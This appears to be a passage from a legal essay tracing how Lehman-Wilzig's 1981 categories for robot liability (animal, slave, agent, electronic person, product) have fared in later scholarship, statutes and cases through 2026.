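2. The rules for animals rest on the fact that animals are conscious and, to some degree, act of their own accord.
3. Applying those rules to AI would therefore grant it consciousness and perhaps some free will.
4. Once the law grants that a being has a mind, it will have to give that being a fuller status as its powers grow.

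The first premise is fine, but the second fails because courts have borrowed the animal rules for things that have no mind. In *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case of the 1860s, water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. Mr Justice Blackburn reasoned from the old rule that people who keep cattle must stop them from straying, and saw no difference in principle between cattle and water, filth or stenches. The mill owner had to pay. Cattle and water both do damage if they escape, and a court could say the same of a robot.

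The third premise then fails too. Even a measure aimed at the animal itself doesn't have to involve judging its mind. Chesterman compares putting down a vicious dog with taking a faulty vehicle off the road, because neither requires a finding of guilt. By 2007 Lehman-Wilzig himself had dropped the part about free will.

Animals are also the best evidence against the fourth premise. People have long accepted that animals are conscious, and keepers have been liable for them since antiquity, yet animals are still not legal persons. In 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, asked New York courts to free four captive chimpanzees. Chesterman recounts that an appeal court did not dispute the evidence of their self-awareness and advanced cognitive abilities, but refused the request because chimpanzees could not bear legal duties. This was a poor reason, since babies cannot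 bear them either, but it shows how easily a court can recognise a mind without granting legal personhood. In 2022 New York's highest court also refused to free an elephant named Happy.

Things without minds can also have legal status. Solum mentions temples in ancient Rome and a family idol in India. An appeal court appointed a lawyer for the idol in a custody dispute. Chesterman adds a river in New Zealand. None of these, nor any ship or company, had to be given the legal status of an animal first.

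Lehman-Wilzig could reply that AI, unlike chimpanzees, gets more intelligent from one decade to the next. His comparison with slaves was about how legal status follows growing powers. Classifying AI with animals might then matter because it gets judges used to talking about what the machine "wanted" or "knew", and Solum's jurors would be more willing to believe an AI if they already talked this way. Chesterman observes that the categories of legal persons have mostly expanded over time. In one of the chimpanzee cases, Judge Fahey wrote that a chimpanzee may not be a person but is "not merely a thing", expressing the kind of unease that Lehman-Wilzig expected to grow.

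That reply makes further legal change plausible but not inevitable. It also makes the animal stage unnecessary. If growing powers drive the change, they would do so just as well starting from product liability.

### The electronic person

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider a special status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". This came close to full legal personhood, the far end of Lehman-Wilzig's range, and skipped the intermediate categories. The resolution opens with a reference to Frankenstein's monster, but so does much writing about robots, so the reference is no evidence that its drafters knew the 1981 paper.

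The Parliament's main reason was to make someone answerable for damage. Chesterman shows why electronic persons would be a poor way to do this. If a central fund pays the damages, the scheme is really compulsory insurance, and the robot's personhood is a formality. If the robot has to pay from its own assets, companies have an incentive to move their risks onto robots with few assets. Companies already protect their investors in a similar way, but the law accepts the drawback there in order to encourage investment.

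In 2018 more than 250 scientists, engineers and other specialists signed an open letter opposing electronic personhood for robots on legal and ethical grounds. Chesterman thinks some ethical objections wrongly assumed that a robot with legal status would receive all the rights of a human. The European Commission did not propose electronic persons. In October 2020 the European Parliament itself said in a resolution on AI liability that giving AI systems legal personality was not necessary. The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead puts duties on the people and organisations that develop, supply and use the systems.

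An AI might gain some of the benefits of personhood without a new law. The American legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up a limited liability company, put an AI in control and then resign, leaving the company with no human members. Chesterman calls this a "somewhat tortured" reading of the law. Even if the arrangement worked, the company would be the legal person and the AI would still be property.

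### Laws against AI personhood

Some American states have done the opposite of what Lehman-Wilzig predicted. Idaho banned AI personhood in 2022. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognising AI personhood. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would also declare AI systems nonsentient and stop them from owning property or running companies. It is unconfirmed whether Ohio had enacted the bill by late 2026.

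All three statutes deny legal personhood to animals and parts of the natural environment as well as to AI, and Utah's list extends to plants, weather and astronomical objects. The statutes are probably in large part a reaction to campaigns for the rights of rivers and animals, so they are weak evidence that legislators feared robots in particular. Utah is still a counterexample to the inevitability claim, because it makes dog owners strictly liable for injuries their dogs cause but forbids legal personhood for dogs.

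These statutes show that whether AI becomes a legal person depends on political decisions, as McNally and Inayatullah said in 1988. A later legislature can repeal any of the statutes, so they do not rule out AI personhood in the future.

Opponents of AI personhood have good instrumental arguments at present. In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024), Birhane and two co-authors argue that the nearest legal comparison to robot rights is corporate rights, which have often strengthened companies against workers and consumers. On this view, rights for machines would mostly shield the firms that make them. The article also makes the stronger claim that machines are not the kind of thing that can have rights at all, but the danger of corporate abuse is not evidence for that claim.

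The more serious case for personhood rests on inherent reasons and mostly concerns future systems. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) tentatively favours recognising some advanced AIs as persons in their own right, but accepts that treating AI as property was adequate for the systems of its day. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel expects a period in which nobody can tell whether an AI is a moral person. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for AI Systems* (2023), he writes that people could then sacrifice real human interests for machines that have no interests worth the sacrifice, or do terrible wrongs to machines that have such interests. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have in effect accepted the second risk, because their bans on AI personhood make no exception for an AI that turns out to be conscious.

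## Tort, agency and criminal liability after 1981

Lawyers writing about robot accidents, contracts and crimes have used most of Lehman-Wilzig's categories, but few can be shown to have taken them from him. The Italian legal scholar Andrea Bertolini certainly read the article, but he disagreed with it. Lehman-Wilzig had argued that lawyers must consider every possibility, with science fiction's help, because nobody can tell in advance what is truly impossible and what is merely fantastic. Bertolini quotes this in a footnote to *Robots as Products* (first published in 2013) and objects that science fiction does not give a more accurate estimate of future technology. He is right about legislation, because being unable to separate the possible from the fantastic is a reason to wait before making rules for either. Fiction can still help in finding cases where an existing rule would fail.

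It is unconfirmed whether the best-known later works cite the article, including Chopra and White's *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Hallevy's *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010) and Ugo Pagallo's writing on robots and Roman slavery. For most of these writers, the only evidence of influence is resemblance. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021), for example, covers products, animals, slaves, electronic persons and agents, a list very close to Lehman-Wilzig's, but it is also unconfirmed whether it cites him. Chopra and White's earlier paper, *Artificial Agents* (2004), cites Solum but not Lehman-Wilzig.

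### Agents and instruments

Lehman-Wilzig thought agency law "tailor-made" for the humanoid because an agent needs very little legal capacity. The philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White also applied agency law, but they started with shopping websites. Contract law traditionally requires two parties who agree on terms and intend to be bound by them. When a website sells a laptop, the program cannot be a party because it is not a legal person, and nobody at the shop has considered that particular sale.

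In the 2004 paper, Chopra and White compared five ways round the problem. They differ mainly in who bears the loss when a program behaves erratically. Suppose a shop's pricing program offers a £900 laptop for £9 and a customer orders it:

| How the law treats the program | Must the shop sell at £9? | Other claims |
|---|---|---|
| A mere tool | Yes, whatever the program did | The shop may recover its loss from the designer |
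| A means of making a standing offer to the public, or of showing an intention to agree (two separate theories) | Generally not, if no reasonable customer would think the shop agreed to that price | None in particular |
| A legal agent without personhood | Only if the sale was within the authority the shop gave the program, or led customers to think it had | The customer may have a claim against the designer, but cannot sue the program |
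| A legal person | As for a legal agent | The customer can also sue the program for exceeding its authority |

The tool theory is the strictest, and holds the shop responsible for more than it would be if a human sales clerk had acted. Chopra and White expected the theory to survive for some time because it was convenient and mostly fair, but they expected agency to suit more independent programs better. They distinguished independence from unpredictability, since a good employee makes decisions alone and still stays within known limits.

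Chopra and White's 2011 book proposed treating programs as legal agents straight away and leaving personhood for later. In a blog post, *Artificial Agents and the Law*, Chopra (2012) complained that most people responding to the book had focused on the personhood chapter and ignored the more modest proposal about agency. In another 2012 post, he gave a reason for treating programs as agents that is unrelated to contracts. A company that scans customers' emails may argue that it has not invaded their privacy because no human reads them, but this defence fails if the scanning program is the company's agent.

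The two accounts conflict over the mental capacity an agent needs. Lehman-Wilzig cited authority that an agent could be "even insane", whereas Chopra and White said that an agent must be of sound mind, meaning able to understand the nature of the act. They conceded that the law would have to adapt this rule for programs.

American agency law presents a more basic obstacle to treating robots as agents. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, points out that an agent must be a person under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of the law, which tries to separate persons from "mere instrumentalities". This is awkward for Lehman-Wilzig, because his case for robot agency began with the observation that the common law in some respects treats an agent as "a mere instrument". The *Restatement* excludes robots because of the same likeness to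 tools that he relied on to include them.

In 2012 Chopra questioned the view that programs are mere tools, asking whether autonomous robots are really the same as hammers. They plainly are not, but the law often puts very different things in one category because the same rule suits them. Whether the law treats a robot as an agent or an instrument often makes no difference to the person it injures. In *Machines Without Principals*, Vladeck calls present machines "agents or instruments" of people and companies, and sees no need to re-examine liability rules where humans are clearly involved in a machine's decisions.

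Courts have mostly been able to decide cases by treating computers as instruments. *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a commentary by the Canadian technology lawyer Sookman (2024), cites an American decision from 1972, nine years before Lehman-Wilzig's article, that held an insurance company to a renewal made by its computer. Since 1999, nearly all American states have adopted a uniform statute under which "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human reviews it. The statute defines these agents as programs or other automated means and gives them no legal status.

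A Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2*, put more strain on the instrument view. In 2017, after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a customer's trading program sold ether at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange cancelled the trades. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the exchange had no right to cancel them. To decide whether the customer had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer had known when he wrote the software. This approach is sensible for a program that follows fixed rules. But an AI agent built on a language model may have no line of code that sets its prices, so a court would learn much less from its programmer's state of mind.

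### The airline's chatbot

The best-known case about whether a chatbot is responsible for its own statements concerned a refund. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket date. It also linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept such requests after travel. Moffatt applied for a refund after flying but did not receive one.

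In the small claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was just part of the website. Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

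The case is weak evidence about how courts will treat AI. The airline never explained its argument, and Rivers was the one who described the chatbot as a separate entity in summarizing it. He found that the airline itself had failed to take reasonable care, so he did not need to decide what the chatbot was. According to Sookman, a later report in a Canadian bar magazine said that the chatbot did not use AI. Treating the chatbot as an agent would not have helped Air Canada either, because a company is generally responsible for what its agents tell customers in the course of their work.

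Scholars have turned more to agency law since companies began selling AI agents, which carry out long tasks, such as booking a trip or writing software, with little supervision. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, use agency law to identify likely problems and ask how computer science could solve them. Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents*, combines agency law with the economics of getting one person to act faithfully for another, but doubts that the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, will work on systems so fast and so hard to interpret. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, treat AI systems as "non-personal agents" whose conduct the law attributes to identifiable people and companies. This approach keeps the rule Lehman-Wilzig liked, that the principal is liable regardless of the agent's legal capacity, but drops the requirement that the agent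 be a person.

### Slaves with a budget

Lehman-Wilzig used slave law to ask who pays when a slave injures someone. Later writers have focused more on how Romans did business through slaves. A slave could not own property, but a master could set aside a fund, the peculium, for the slave to manage almost as if it were the slave's own. Someone who traded with the slave could sue the master, normally only up to the value of the fund, but a master who had ordered the transaction owed the whole debt. The Society for Computers and Law's *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* describes this as a balance between protecting masters from errant slaves and assuring traders that they could safely deal with slaves, and considers whether it would suit software.

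Pagallo, an Italian legal scholar, developed the idea into a "digital peculium". Suppose a firm gives a trading program a fund of €50,000 and the program runs up debts of €200,000. The creditors could claim only the €50,000, not the firm's other assets. People dealing with the program would need some way to check the size of its fund. Izumo, in *Digital Specific Property of Robots*, discusses the proposal as an alternative to electronic personhood, which he considers premature for current robots.

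The peculium is a much better model for contracts than for injuries. A trader can inspect the fund and decline to deal, but an intruder shot by a robot guard has no such choice. Roman law did not use the peculium for injuries. A capped fund would leave injured people with much of the loss unless the law required a large minimum fund or insurance, and compulsory insurance does not need a Roman model. Even for contracts, a firm can already limit its losses by putting the trading program in a subsidiary with €50,000.

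Gunkel (2023), in *Both/And*, objects to the whole comparison. He notes that slavery attracts people who think robots are neither ordinary things nor persons, because Roman slaves were in some ways both. He calls the modern proposals "Slavery 2.0" and argues that they create more and worse problems than they solve. The objection is strong against giving robots the status of slaves. If a robot has no interests of its own, "slave" is a misleading name for equipment, and if it does have interests, the law would be creating a class of beings to exploit. The objection is weaker against the peculium, since a legislature could require a fund for each trading program without calling anything a slave.

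Comparisons with animals have received less attention. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Analogues* suggests treating especially risky systems, such as autonomous weapons, like wild animals, and systems with a proven safety record like domestic ones. Lehman-Wilzig drew a similar contrast in 2007 between the goring ox and the docile sheep. At common law, the keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable for the harm it does, while the keeper of a dog was traditionally strictly liable only after learning that the particular dog was dangerous. The rule for dogs would work badly for software, because a dog's first bite injures one person, while a fault in a program can injure people wherever a copy is running before anyone has had a warning.

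### Three ways to convict

Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli scholar of criminal law, opened his 2010 article with a death in a Japanese motorcycle factory in 1981, the year of "Frankenstein Unbound". He wrote that a robot identified a worker as a threat to its mission and calculated that the best way to remove him was to push him into another machine. In fact, the worker, Kenji Urada, had gone inside the safety barrier to repair the robot without shutting it down completely, and its arm pushed him into a grinding machine. Industrial robots of that time could not identify threats. Hallevy's account shows how easily a writer can read intent into a machine's movements, which is a serious danger for a theory of robot crime.

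Hallevy proposed three models of liability. The robot guard from the 1981 categories illustrates how they differ:

1. **Perpetration via another.** The owner programs the guard to shoot a business rival. Criminal law already convicts an adult who uses a small child to commit a crime, and treats the child as an innocent instrument. Here the owner is the murderer and the robot is the instrument.
2. **Natural and probable consequence.** The owner tells the guard to stop thefts, and it shoots someone. The owner or programmer did not want this, but is guilty of a crime of negligence if a reasonable person in the same position would have foreseen it. Someone who sent the robot to commit a robbery could also answer for a killing along the way.
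3. **Direct liability.** The guard itself is guilty, if it performed the forbidden act and had the required mental state. A human may be guilty alongside it.

The third model depends on what mens rea requires. Hallevy argues that knowledge means taking in and processing information, that intent means having an aim and acting to achieve it, and that a machine can do both. Most crimes do not require hatred or any other feeling. Hallevy maintains in *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles* that all three models fit within current definitions of criminal law.

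His definition of knowledge requires too little to support blame. A burglar alarm takes in and processes information, but nobody thinks it knows that a burglar is in the house. Intent is harder to dismiss, because current AI agents can plan over many steps and explain that what they are doing is illegal. But a six-year-old can also intend to hit someone and know that it is wrong, and the law still does not convict the child. The law also requires the capacity to respond to reasons that makes punishment fair, and evidence of planning does not settle whether a machine has that capacity.

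Punishment is a separate difficulty because a program can have thousands of identical copies. Hallevy matched human penalties with machine ones, such as deletion for execution and a period out of use for imprisonment. Chopra and White imagined programs that change their goals in response to the threat of punishment, which would let the law influence their behavior. But deleting the copy that ran the guard leaves the others unchanged, and retraining them all is closer to repairing them than punishing them.

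*Machina Sapiens Criminalis*, an Australian discussion of Hallevy in Bar News, compares punishing robots to punishing companies, which courts already do even though companies have no minds or bodies either. A fine on a company works because managers and shareholders lose money. If a fine on a robot works the same way, by taking money from its owner, the state could just fine the owner.

Lehman-Wilzig was also interested in crimes by humanoids. He and Hallevy both drew on the law's treatment of children and the insane, but they used it differently. Lehman-Wilzig looked for the legal status that suits a machine, which then determines who is responsible for what it does. Hallevy assessed each offence separately, so the same robot guard could be an instrument in one shooting and a defendant in another. Hallevy's method is better for criminal law, because guilt depends on what somebody did and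 knew on a particular occasion.

Prosecutors have so far concentrated on humans. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona, in 2018, they decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Sachoulidou's *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* (2024) examines two main approaches. Legislators could create new endangerment offences for AI, or courts could accept that some risks are permissible. The article favours regulation, partly because negligence is hard to prove without predictable systems and settled standards of care. Mukherjee and Chang's *Operational Agency* offers courts a way to use an AI system's observable behaviour as evidence after the event, and to map how people, organisations and AI systems together caused the harm.

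### Product liability in late 2026

When robots killed people, lawyers turned to product liability, the first category on Lehman-Wilzig's list. In 1979 the arm of a parts-retrieval robot killed Robert Williams at a Ford plant in Michigan, and in 1983 a jury ordered the robot's manufacturer to pay his family $10 million. Most such claims still rely on product liability, which has been expanding. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance software, although it put most of the blame on the driver.

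The European Union has gone furthest in adapting the category. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. The 1985 directive continues to cover older products. The new one removes several of the difficulties that lawyers raised about robots in the 1980s:

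- Software is a product, including AI, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.
- A court deciding whether a product is defective must take account of its ability to go on learning after sale.
- A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise later if it still controls the product, for instance through updates. Anyone else who substantially modifies the product takes on a manufacturer's liability.
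- If technical complexity makes a defect or its effects excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume them once the claimant has shown that they are likely. The manufacturer may then try to prove otherwise.

These rules largely answer a manufacturer's defence that the guard was in good order when it left the factory and has since reprogrammed itself. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss, so a passenger whom a chatbot misled about a refund would still need to rely on other law. The European Commission proposed a companion directive on fault-based claims involving AI in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

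American law is less settled, partly because a leading summary of it defines a product as tangible property. The mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who killed himself after long exchanges with a chatbot, sued its developer, Character Technologies. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims go ahead where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, brought similar claims against OpenAI in August 2025. It is unconfirmed whether any such claim had reached a verdict by late 2026. Gervais and Nay apply their theory of attribution to wrongful-death claims of this kind, which shows that agency law and product liability can be alternative grounds for liability on the same facts.

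Even where software counts as a product, the victim has to show what was wrong with it. American law separates manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its intended design, from design defects, where the design itself is unsafe. Liability for manufacturing defects is strict, while design defect claims often depend on whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would help victims considerably. But a manufacturing defect usually makes one item worse than the rest of the batch, whereas every copy of an AI model is based on the same training data. The argument is most convincing where the data fell short of the developer's own specification. Herbosch thinks tort law needs refinements of this sort rather than an overhaul.

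The law has therefore stretched Lehman-Wilzig's first category to cover software, and relies on ordinary negligence for much of the rest, rather than moving to his later categories. His attention to humanoids made this hard to foresee. A humanoid leaves the factory for its owner's home, and the owner gradually becomes the natural person to blame. A chatbot runs on computers that its developer or another company controls, and the developer can change its behaviour overnight for everyone who uses it. Because a chatbot harms people mostly through words, developers can raise freedom of speech as a defence, which the manufacturer of an armed robot guard would not do. One company may also train the model, a second build it into an app and a third offer the app to customers, and none of them closely resembles a slave's master or a child's parent.

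By 2007 Lehman-Wilzig had noticed that ordinary computers were directing traffic and trading shares without continual instructions. He used them to illustrate the difference between a servant and an agent, but did not return to the question of who is liable for their mistakes.
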